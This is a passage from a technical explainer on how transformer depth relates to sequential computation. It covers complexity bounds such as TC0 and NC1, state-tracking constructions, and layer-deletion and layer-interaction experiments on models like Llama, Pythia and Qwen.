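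The original compression view doesn't predict this valley. Once a layer discards information about the input, later layers can't recover it, but the token vectors spread out again toward the end of the network. When Skean and colleagues tested each layer's activations on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, some middle layer did better than the last one in nearly every task. The average gains were 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

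They suggest that the middle layers balance keeping information against removing noise, and that the last layer may be too specialized in predicting the next token. Even if it is, it may still contain the information needed for the 32 tasks, but in a form that the model's output step can use more easily than a simple classifier can.

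## What sequential steps make possible in theory

On the program view, depth lets a network carry out steps that depend on each other. In principle, width can replace depth, because a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output step) can approximate any continuous function if that layer is wide enough. But a deeper network can need far less width, and theorists have worked out how much less for some tasks.

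### Folding a line ten times

Telgarsky's sawtooth shows how large the saving can be. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, cite Telgarsky's 2016 paper among the results in which a shallower network needs exponentially more width. The sawtooth starts from the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the second half:

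$$t(x) = 2\max(0,\ x) - 4\max(0,\ x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

One layer with two ReLU units computes the tent map $t(x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $t(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, covering the whole interval twice. A second layer that applies the same map to $t(x)$ therefore produces two tents, with peaks at $x = 1/4$ and $x = 3/4$. Each further layer doubles the number of tents, so ten layers, with 20 units in total, produce 512 tents, or 1,024 straight pieces.

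In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit can bend the graph at only one point. A graph with 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so the layer needs at least 1,023 units. Most of the reduction in units comes from the first few extra layers. Two layers of 32 units, or 64 in total, are enough because each layer can multiply the number of pieces by 32. Five layers of four units use 20 in total, the same as ten layers of two.

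A rough copy of the sawtooth doesn't take many fewer units than an exact one. The sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at 1,025 evenly spaced points. The output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 straight pieces, so it crosses one half at most 101 times and is on the wrong side of one half for at least 45% of the points.

The value after five of the ten layers is a sawtooth with 32 pieces. It is a poor estimate of the final value and no more abstract than the input, but the sixth layer requires it as input, so it is a partial result in the program view's sense.

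### Circuits of fixed depth

The sawtooth takes one number as input, whereas a language model has to handle texts of many lengths. Complexity theorists study how depth relates to input length using circuits, which are networks of gates that take and produce yes-or-no values. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) defines the two classes of problems that matter most here.

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels, using gates that count. A majority gate, for example, outputs yes if more than half of its inputs are yes. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, but the number of levels may not grow at all.
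- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if the number of levels grows in proportion to $\log n$. Doubling the input then adds a fixed number of levels.

Checking whether a string has more a's than b's is in TC0, since one majority gate can do it. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because two-input gates can compute a majority in about $\log n$ levels. Nobody has proved that NC1 contains any problem outside TC0.

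A transformer with a fixed number of layers falls in TC0, a class defined by threshold circuits. These circuits can do the multiplications, sums and divisions in attention and the MLP in a fixed number of levels, provided that the numbers have only about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the text. If one layer needs $c$ levels, $L$ layers need $cL$, which doesn't depend on $n$. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the transformer stays in TC0 even if its width grows as a power of $n$.

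Tracking the order of five cups as someone shuffles them is a problem that is probably outside TC0. The input is a list of moves, each of which rearranges the cups in one of 120 ways, and the answer is their final order. This problem is complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a shuffle of five cups. If fixed-depth threshold circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Five is the smallest number of cups that makes the problem this hard, because shuffles of four cups break down into simpler counting steps, which threshold circuits can perform.

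Fixed-depth transformers are provably in TC0. If TC0 differs from NC1, which is unproven, they can't track five cups through shuffles of every length. The claim that a fixed-depth transformer would need a width that grows faster than any power of $n$ depends on the same assumption.

Complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but the question was still open in November 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from that month, assumes the difference in order to prove limits on transformers. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), also from November, describes a weaker result as a major open problem. That result, which would follow from separating TC0 from NC1, is a proof that some problem needs more than polynomially many gates in threshold circuits of depth two.

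That month, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP. But in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

### Eight moves in three rounds

A person would track the cups one move at a time, so eight moves would take eight steps. A network can do it in three rounds, because two moves in a row amount to a single rearrangement, and it doesn't matter which neighboring moves the network combines first.

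Suppose the eight moves swap the cups in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, and finally 4 and 5. Each position in the text starts with its own move. In the first round, it combines that move with the one from the previous position. In the second round, it combines its result with the one from two positions earlier, and in the third, it combines its new result with the one from four positions earlier. The table shows each combined move as the order it would produce from cups that start as ABCDE.

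| | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | BCADE (moves 1–2) | ABDEC (moves 3–4) | EDCBA (moves 5–6) | BACED (moves 7–8) |
| After round 2 | BCADE (moves 1–2) | BCDEA (moves 1–4) | CEDBA (moves 3–6) | DECAB (moves 5–8) |
| After round 3 | BCADE (moves 1–2) | BCDEA (moves 1–4) | AEDCB (moves 1–6) | EADBC (moves 1–8) |

After round 2, position 8 holds the composite of moves 5 to 8. The running arrangement, EADBC, also depends on the first four moves, so a probe for it at position 8 would fail in this layer, although the network is one round from the answer. If only the final order matters, the network never needs to compute the arrangement after three, five, six or seven moves.

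A network that solves a sequential task therefore doesn't have to store the steps a person would write down. If a probe can't find those steps, the network may still be computing the answer in another way.

The shortcut requires more storage per position. Someone who follows a single cup only has to remember which of the five places it is in. A network that combines moves 5 to 8 before it has computed the cup's place after move 4 has to store where the cup would go from each of the five places. If moves can also put several cups in one place, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible composites.

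The saving in steps is much larger for longer inputs, since 1,000 moves take ten rounds and a million take 20. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) built transformers that use this method. But Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the construction needs different weights for each input length and has no residual connections, so it isn't clear that a standard transformer could use it.

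### Layers in proportion to the logarithm of the length

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with residual connections can use the shortcut too. Their theorem covers every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading from left to right. Tracking five cups takes such a machine with 120 states. For a string of length $n$, a transformer needs no more than

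$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A string of 64 symbols takes 29 layers. One of 262,144 symbols takes 77, slightly fewer than the 80 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

A looped model can do the same on strings of any length with one set of weights. It runs a block of eight layers once per round, then nine final layers. The block is longer than four layers because the model must compute in every round which positions to combine, while a model with separate layers can store this in its weights. The block also has to remove its temporary values from the residual stream, or they would interfere with the next round. This is the "memory management" that Elhage and colleagues saw hints of in trained models.

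Similar doubling can determine whether a route connects two points in a network. Let $B_r(i, j)$ be true if a route of at most $2^r$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. Then $B_{r+1}(i, j)$ is true if some point $k$ has both $B_r(i, k)$ and $B_r(k, j)$. On the route A–B–C–D–E, the first round connects A to C and C to E, and the second connects A to E. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses two layers per round and 18 others, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. But it reduces depth by doing much more computation in parallel, and needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 points. The claim that fixed-depth transformers can't solve this problem at every size is conditional, like the one about the cups.

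They also trained ordinary transformers on the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, which are as hard to track as all 120. The models trained on 100 million sequences and had to give the running arrangement after every move. For each depth and width, Merrill and Sabharwal took the best of several runs and recorded the latest move at which accuracy still reached 95%. If $n$ is that move, $d$ the number of layers and $w$ the width, these lines fit the results well:

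$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\qquad n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$$

The first line is fitted to models with 6 to 24 layers and a width of 512, and the second to six-layer models with widths of 128 to 1,024. On these lines, going from 6 layers to 24 raises the limit from about 23 moves to about 310, while doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 raises it only from about 23 to about 30.

Doubling the length thus takes about five more layers, close to the four in the construction, so the trained models may combine moves in a similar way. Accuracy alone can't show that they do. The width results are also limited because they cover only four widths.

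### Depth bounds without the conjecture

Some limits on shallow transformers hold whether or not TC0 differs from NC1. They concern tasks that a slightly deeper transformer can do easily, so they don't settle the larger question.

According to *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025), Chen, Peng and Wu proved the first such trade-off between depth and width. The task is to apply several functions in a row, such as lookup tables that give a person's city, that city's country and that country's currency. To apply $k + 1$ functions, a transformer with $k$ layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length $n$. One more layer reduces this to a power of $\log n$. A width that grows as a power of $n$ soon becomes impractical, but TC0 allows it, so the bound doesn't separate the two classes.

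Yang and colleagues found a strict hierarchy, in which every added layer makes new tasks possible. They use C-RASP, a relative of RASP. Its programs count how many positions so far meet some condition and compare the counts. A condition can itself depend on counts, and a program's depth is the number of nested levels of counting. The earlier bracket program, for example, needs two levels because it counts flags that depend on counts of brackets.

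Yang and colleagues proved that C-RASP programs of depth $k$ can recognize exactly what transformers with $k$ layers can, if the transformers round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. They also showed that a transformer of this kind with $k$ layers can recognize strings made of $k + 2$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, but not $k + 3$ (the string "aabbba" has three blocks).

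The proof assumes that a shallow program exists and removes its levels of counting one at a time. A string can be drawn as a path on a grid, with one step right for each a and one step up for each b. Each of the program's innermost comparisons, such as whether twice the number of a's exceeds three times the number of b's, divides the grid along a straight line. A large enough grid contains a rectangle that none of these lines crosses. Each innermost comparison has the same result everywhere inside the rectangle, so the proof can remove that level. Eventually only one level remains, and the output of a one-level program doesn't depend on the order of the symbols. But the task still depends on their order even inside the rectangle, so the shallow program can't exist.

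Trained transformers followed the prediction closely. Yang and colleagues tested whether models could handle strings longer than those in training.

| Blocks in the string | Layers required in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with the required layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

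For 12 blocks, ten layers are enough in theory, but training didn't produce a reliable solution. Some shallower models also did better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out only perfect recognition.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, found a sharp difference between one-layer and two-layer transformers. Their transformer receives a list of one-way links between $N$ points and writes out a search that follows links and backtracks at dead ends. To choose the next point, it has to find a link that starts at the current point, but each link's start and end are separate tokens.

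In a two-layer network, the first layer copies each start to the token after it, and the second finds the copy that matches the current point. An induction head works the same way. In a one-layer network, a single attention step has to deliver information about the whole list, because no earlier layer has connected each start with its end. Size here means the number of heads times the vector length times the bits per number. The required size grows in proportion to $N^2$ with one layer and $N \log N$ with two. For 1,000 points, ignoring constants, that is about 1,000,000 with one layer and 10,000 with two.

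Additional layers let the model look ahead before it chooses. With $k$ layers it can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ links ahead, which is 2 links for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten.

### Four levels of state tracking

Many tasks that require a model to keep track of changes are easier than shuffling cups. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* distinguishes four levels, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a computer program:

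1. Setting a value once, as in `let x = 4`.
2. Overwriting it with a new value, as in `x = 4` and later `x = 2`.
3. Updating it from its own value, as in `x = x + 5`, with the count starting again at some maximum.
4. Exchanging it with another variable, as when `x` and `y` swap values.

The tasks a transformer can solve with a fixed number of layers depend on the precision of its numbers. Transformers that match C-RASP can solve only some of the tasks at the second level, and the proof of this limit doesn't rely on a conjecture. Another theoretical model, which uses numbers with about $\log n$ bits and heads that average over the best-matching positions, can solve every task at the first three levels. If TC0 differs from NC1, it can't solve every task at the fourth.

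The construction for the first three levels splits a task into simple components and assigns a block of layers to each, so harder tasks need more layers but longer inputs don't. A component that counts up to a prime number and starts again takes eight layers.

Recurrent networks avoid the limit because they carry a state from one token to the next, so they take more sequential steps on longer texts. One version of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that stores its state in a matrix, can solve all four levels using fixed-precision numbers.

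### Problems that seem to have no shortcut

Shuffling cups has a parallel shortcut, but other problems may not. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial width can solve it with a depth that grows only as some power of $\log n$, and inherently serial otherwise. Shuffling five cups is parallel by this definition. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning, decision making and simulating physical systems, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation.

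One example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors, so eight rules define the whole system. No known general method can find a cell's value 1,000 rows later without computing the rows in between.

Combining updates doesn't help much with Rule 110, unlike combining moves of the cups. Four moves of the cups still amount to one of 120 permutations, but four updates of Rule 110 make a cell depend on nine cells, so a table for the combined update has $2^9 = 512$ entries. After 100 updates, a cell can depend on 201 cells, and the table would have $2^{201}$ entries.

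The claim that such problems are inherently serial depends on a different conjecture, that some problems solvable in polynomial time are not parallel in this sense. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also note that the claim concerns the hardest cases. A parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice, or approximate the answer well enough. This weakens the hypothesis most for mathematical questions, which they also consider inherently serial, because the questions people ask may not include the hardest cases.

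Repeating a computation doesn't always add serial power. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues proved that a diffusion model, which generates output by removing noise over many steps, stays within TC0 if the network it runs at each step is in TC0. But chain of thought can take a transformer beyond TC0 if there are enough steps.

### Long inputs and trained networks

The impossibility results for fixed-depth transformers concern inputs that can grow without limit. They don't rule out a solution for a prompt of 50 moves, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction handles 50 moves with 29 layers.

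The results also depend on whether a theorem assumes exact or rounded arithmetic. An earlier proof showed that, with exact numbers, a version of Gated DeltaNet restricted to positive eigenvalues can't tell whether a string's length is even or odd. Yet when *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested trained models of this type, they succeeded at the third level, which involves the same kind of counting. The paper proves that rounding can make the even-or-odd task possible, though the trained models may have used another method.

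Training can also fall short of what the theory allows. In the same experiments, transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, learned the first level at those lengths but became unreliable on much longer sequences, although suitable weights exist for any length. At the fourth level, they didn't fully learn even the lengths in their training data. The researchers also tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. These did well at the first two levels but fell to chance at the third and fourth somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

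Ma and Sojoudi give one of the few proofs that training produces the construction. They showed that a continuous version of gradient descent trains a two-layer transformer to search, and that the trained model also works on networks of links it has not seen. The proof requires carefully chosen training examples and doesn't cover the deeper models that search further ahead.

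## Whether trained layers build on one another

A network with many layers can carry out long chains of dependent steps, but a trained network might not use its layers that way. If the layers do carry out dependent steps, removing or reordering them should ruin the result. If each layer only refines the result so far, the network should still work after losing one, as residual image networks did in the deletion experiments described earlier. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models.

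### Removing and reordering layers

Belrose and colleagues deleted a transformer's layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised the perplexity, a measure of prediction error. (A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.)

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, on a million tokens of text. They deleted one layer at a time and, in separate tests, swapped two adjacent layers. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, except when the change affected the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer left the models highly uncertain about every prediction, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than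 deleting one, so many middle layers can contribute even when run out of order.

Lad and colleagues suggest that layers do different work at different depths. In their account, the earliest layers join neighboring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features. After about halfway, layers turn these features into predictions, and the last layers remove features that are no longer useful. Some measurements fit this proposal. Attention to the previous five tokens falls with depth, and MLP units that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint. In the last layers, units that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them. However, the proposed stages overlap, and the measurements average over many kinds of token.

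Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered many middle layers at once, mainly in the 32-layer Llama2-7B. They skipped these layers, reversed their order or ran them in random order, leaving the first and last few layers unchanged. Performance declined gradually in each case. Skipping did the most damage and random order the least.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one was by far the most harmful change, worse than removing them. Middle layers therefore aren't interchangeable, which is evidence against a strict form of refinement in which every layer applies the same function. But part of the damage occurred simply because the repeated layer pushed the activations away from anything the later layers had received in training, much as the repeated last block did in the image network.

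Another version fed the same input to all the middle layers and averaged their outputs, so no middle layer could use another's result. Scores on most benchmarks again declined gradually, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, dropped abruptly. Running this parallel block three times in a row improved the scores. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have supplied the right input. The extra rounds could also help by offsetting the averaging, which shrinks each layer's addition to a tenth of its size when ten layers run in parallel. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as this explanation would predict.

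Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers permanently. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the stream before and after it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l \rVert\, \lVert h_{l+n} \rVert}\right)$$

Gromov and colleagues removed the block of layers with the smallest angle between its input and output, usually one of the deeper blocks, and then trained the model briefly to repair the damage. Llama-2 models could lose 45% to 55% of their layers before accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU suddenly fell to chance. The limit was about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. But next-token prediction got steadily worse as they removed more layers, so the deeper layers had been doing something that MMLU didn't measure.

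### Why mathematics suffers most

Removing any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its score on the math benchmark GSM8K. In the experiments on Llama-2-7B, GSM8K scores were also among the fastest to fall. A natural explanation is that mathematics needs a chain of dependent steps, while recalling a fact does not.

The length of the answers could also matter, since a model solving a math problem writes many tokens and can make a mistake at any of them. Gromov and colleagues tested this by having the pruned models write out their reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy held up until they removed many layers, so length alone doesn't seem to be the problem. But the test is weak, because even the unpruned model got only about 43% right this way, versus 69% when it answered directly.

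In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, Llama2-7B had to find the total cost of three sets of clothes. With some middle layers run in parallel, it still set up the right multiplications but got the arithmetic wrong, calculating 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 instead of $49.50 and 3 × $42 as $142 instead of $126.

These errors might mean that multiplication needs several layers in order, or that arithmetic needs more precision than other tasks. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly with noisy scores if the right option still scores highest, but one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. Studies also classify HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, in different ways. Gromov and colleagues call it a reasoning task and found that any pruning reduced performance on it, while Sun and colleagues call it a "semantic" task and found it less sensitive to layer order than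 mathematics. A task's sensitivity to missing layers is therefore weak evidence that it requires sequential steps.

### What the second half of Llama 3.1 70B does

A more direct test is to remove a layer and see whether later layers do something different. Csordás and colleagues ran this test on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, mostly with ten random problems from GSM8K.

They first measured how much each layer changes the residual stream by dividing the length of its contribution by the length of the stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

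They also measured the cosine between each contribution and the stream. If the stream is (4, 0), a contribution of (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 and strengthens what is there. A contribution of (−1, 0) has a cosine of −1 and erases part of it, while (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 and adds something new. After an early phase of strengthening, most layers in the first half tended to erase, and around the middle the model switched back to strengthening. A negative cosine can hide new information, since a contribution of (−1, 1) has a cosine of −0.71 but also adds a new component.

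Then they skipped each layer and measured the relative change in every later layer's contribution, using the formula given earlier. They took the maximum over all positions and problems, because the model might need some layers only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much for the model's output as those in the first half, so the later layers seem to do important work without relying much on one another.

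Skipping layers in the second half of the network only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half therefore doesn't seem to compute partial results that the model reuses later in the text. Part of this is unavoidable, because a layer's output can reach later positions only through attention in the layers above it. The last layers have few layers above them, but a layer just past the middle still has more than 30 above it.

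At about the same depth, from the middle of the model onward, the logit lens's predictions approached the final ones, and the top five tokens of the two increasingly matched. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

Most other models show a similar pattern, though it was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly used each other's results from earlier positions. Around layer 40, a single layer gathered most of that information, and from then on all the earlier computation seemed to matter. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also found that late layers had weak effects in protein sequence models, so the pattern isn't specific to human language. The exception was ESM3, whose weakest layers were mainly the earliest ones.

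### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem step by step within a forward pass, longer problems should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues summarized this in a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later layers at future positions:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Three layers with effects of 1, 2 and 1 have a depth score of 2. If the effects are 1, 1 and 2, the score rises to 2.25.

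They computed the score for MQuAKE, whose questions require using a known number of facts in sequence, and for MATH, whose problems have difficulty ratings. They used 20 random examples for each number of facts and each rating. The score didn't rise with the number of facts or the difficulty rating.

They also erased individual tokens from the stream at each layer by replacing each token's vector with an average one. If a model computes (2 + 3) × 4 in order, it should still need the 4 after it has finished with the 2 and the 3. In the arithmetic examples they studied, every token mattered until about the middle of the network and then stopped mattering. The result was less clear for a question that combined two facts.

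This is evidence against the model using one or a few more layers for each step, but weaker evidence against composition in general. In the previous section, eight moves of the cups took only three rounds. Going from two steps to four in the same way would add only one round, which 20 examples might not reveal. The score also doesn't depend on whether the model answers correctly, so it might stay flat on hard problems because the model never carries out the extra steps.

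Csordás and colleagues next asked whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well it predicted the larger model's activations. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, the layer a quarter of the way through the small model best predicted the layer a quarter of the way through the large one. They infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

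The comparison covers only one pair of models, and such a match would be likely even if the larger model computed something new. Both models predict the next token from the same input, so their layers should correspond roughly from beginning to end. A new partial result could also occupy only a small part of the stream and hardly affect the overall error. Deeper models do tend to perform better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores among 132 open models, even after accounting for width.

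One of their own experiments suggests the opposite. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, using both standard transformers and MoEUT models, which reuse the same layers. In the four examples they examined, all of these models used later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, especially when training didn't require it to predict the questions. Standard transformers can therefore use depth this way. But when they fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, its use of depth changed only marginally.

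*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect from fine-tuning. The models read family stories and had to combine several relationships to work out how two people were related. Before fine-tuning, some of the larger models reached plausible answers in fewer layers on easier questions. Models also generally used more layers to combine information from different tokens as the chain of relationships grew. This limited evidence suggests that pretrained models' use of depth isn't completely fixed. Fine-tuning strengthened the pattern, particularly when it wasn't constrained to preserve the model's general language ability.

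### What layers compute only together

Skipping one layer mixes up what the layer adds by itself with what it makes other layers do. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, separate the two. Let $g_i(h)$ be what layer $i$ adds to a stream $h$. Running layer $i$ and then layer $j$ gives

$$h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))$$

If layer $j$ ignored what layer $i$ wrote, the last term would be $g_j(h)$. The difference between the two measures how much layer $i$ changes the work of layer $j$:

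$$\delta_{ij} = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

For example, suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. Layer $i$ always adds 1, and layer $j$ adds $\max(0,\ h - 1)$. Layer $j$ would add 0 on its own, but it adds 1 after layer $i$, so $\delta_{ij} = 1$.

Subtracting the separate effects of the two layers from their joint effect gives the same result. Let $F^S$ be the stream after running only the layers in the set $S$. In the example, $F^{\{i,j\}} = 3$, $F^{\{i\}} = 2$, $F^{\{j\}} = 1$ and $F^{\varnothing} = 1$, and

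$$\delta_{ij} = F^{\{i,j\}} - F^{\{i\}} - F^{\{j\}} + F^{\varnothing} = 3 - 2 - 1 + 1 = 1$$

This form extends to any number of layers. For three layers, one takes the result of running all three, subtracts the results for each pair, adds back those for each single layer and subtracts the starting value. For a set $T$ of $k$ layers, the general formula is

$$U_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |S|} F^S$$

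Now let the stream start at 0, let layers 1 and 2 each add 1, and let layer 3 add $\max(0,\ h - 1)$. Layer 3 adds nothing unless layers 1 and 2 have both run. The formula gives 3 − (2 + 1 + 1) + (1 + 1 + 0) − 0 = 1. The result for every pair is zero, so measuring only pairs would miss this interaction.

Kim and Lim applied the formula to sets of two to six neighboring layers in seven models, tracking each through training. They divided the size of $U_T$ by the size of what the last layer in the set adds when all the others have run. A value near zero means that no part of what the last layer adds requires the whole set. The ratio can exceed 1 and isn't a percentage.

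| Model | Two layers, start of training | Two layers, end | Six layers, start of training | Six layers, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The value rose during training in every model, for every number of layers from two to six. For OLMo and Amber, the starting point is the earliest published version of the model, not its random initial weights. Even random weights give 0.35 for pairs in Pythia-410M, so an interaction between two layers isn't by itself a sign of useful computation, but the large interactions among many layers come from training.

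To test whether the models use these interactions, Kim and Lim subtracted $U_T$ from the stream after the last layer of the set, then ran the rest of the network. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting $U_T$ raised perplexity more than subtracting the random vector in all 35 cases (seven models times five set sizes). For three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2 for the random vector. The gap was small in Amber-7B, where the factors for four layers were 1.1 and 1.04.

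A random vector is a weak baseline. Most directions in the stream probably have little effect on the model's output, so removing almost anything the layers wrote might do more harm than removing a random vector. A stricter test would remove an equally large part of an update that doesn't depend on earlier layers. Skipping up to six layers also gives the remaining ones inputs they never received in training, as Kim and Lim acknowledge, so the layers' responses to unfamiliar inputs may partly explain the large values.

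In Pythia-410M, the interactions became concentrated in the early layers, just after the first few. In most of the other models, the four consecutive layers with the strongest interactions were also early, and removing them severely damaged the models.

| Model | Original perplexity | After removing the four layers with the strongest interactions | After removing the four with the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
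| Pythia-410M | 34.7 | 15,978 (layers 5–8) | 156 (layers 18–21) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 8,146 (layers 3–6) | 40 (layers 22–25) |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 2,866 (layers 1–4) | 174 (layers 7–10) |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 45 (layers 27–30) | 41 (layers 3–6) |

Amber-7B is the exception, with its strongest interactions near the end of the network and little difference in the cost of removal.

These results are evidence against the idea that layers work independently, like members of an ensemble, but not against refinement, because a layer that corrects an estimate also depends on what earlier layers wrote. In the earlier example, the right answer is 10, the estimate starts at 2 and each step halves the error. For two steps, $\delta$ is 2 − 4 = −2, and the second step adds 2, so the normalized value is 1. It is also exactly 1 for three to six steps. The trained Pythia-410M has values between 0.54 and 0.98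 for these set sizes.

Gentler refinement would give a different pattern. If each step removes a fifth of the error, the value is 0.25 for two steps and about 0.001 for six. The measurements therefore rule out small, smooth corrections of this type, but they can't distinguish large corrections from a program.

### Why similar activations don't prove independence

Activations in neighboring layers are usually very similar, and it is tempting to infer that most layers do nothing new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show why this inference fails. They measure the similarity $s_{lm}$ of every two layers on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing how the layers arrange the same set of texts. For $L$ layers, their effective depth amounts to

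$$D = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l,m} s_{lm}}$$

The sum includes each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. If all the layers are identical, $D$ is 1, and if they are all unrelated, $D$ is $L$.

Suppose three layers write completely unrelated updates of equal size, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. Ignoring the starting vector, the stream contains $u_1$, then $u_1 + u_2$, then $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$. The similarity is 1/2 between the first and second layers, 2/3 between the second and third, and 1/3 between the first and third. Over all nine ordered pairs, including each layer paired with itself, the similarities sum to 6, so the effective depth is 9/6 = 1.5. For $L$ layers, the effective depth is $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. An 80-layer network with completely unrelated updates would have an effective depth of about 1.98.

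Fifteen of the sixteen language models in the study had values 20% to 44% below this reference, mainly because their updates were correlated. But models with random weights scored in the same range. OLMo-2-13B, which has 40 layers, had an effective depth of about 1.2 with either trained or random weights. The measure mostly reflects that each layer adds to a running sum, so it can't show that most layers are unnecessary.

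It also cannot show whether the layers depend on each other. In the three-layer example, the effective depth is 1.5 whether or not the third layer needed $u_2$ to compute $u_3$. A small change to the stream can also be essential. In the bracket program, the flag for a negative balance could be one entry among thousands. Setting it would barely change the activations, but layer 2 would give the wrong verdict without it.

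In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) treat similar layers as functionally equivalent. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found 125 pairs of non-adjacent layers with a similarity of at least 0.8, compared with 26 adjacent pairs. But the model's 28 layers form 351 non-adjacent pairs and only 27 adjacent ones, so the highly similar share is about 36% for non-adjacent pairs and 96% for adjacent ones. They used the similarities to halve the number of layers in thirteen models, then trained the shortened models for 500 steps. The remaining layers may have learned to do some of the removed layers' work during that training, so the result doesn't establish that they had been doing the same work before.

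Pairs of layers with more similar activations tended to interact more weakly in all seven of Kim and Lim's models, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.66. Using similarity to choose which layers to remove worked fairly well in Pythia but not in Amber-7B.

### Longer tasks and agents

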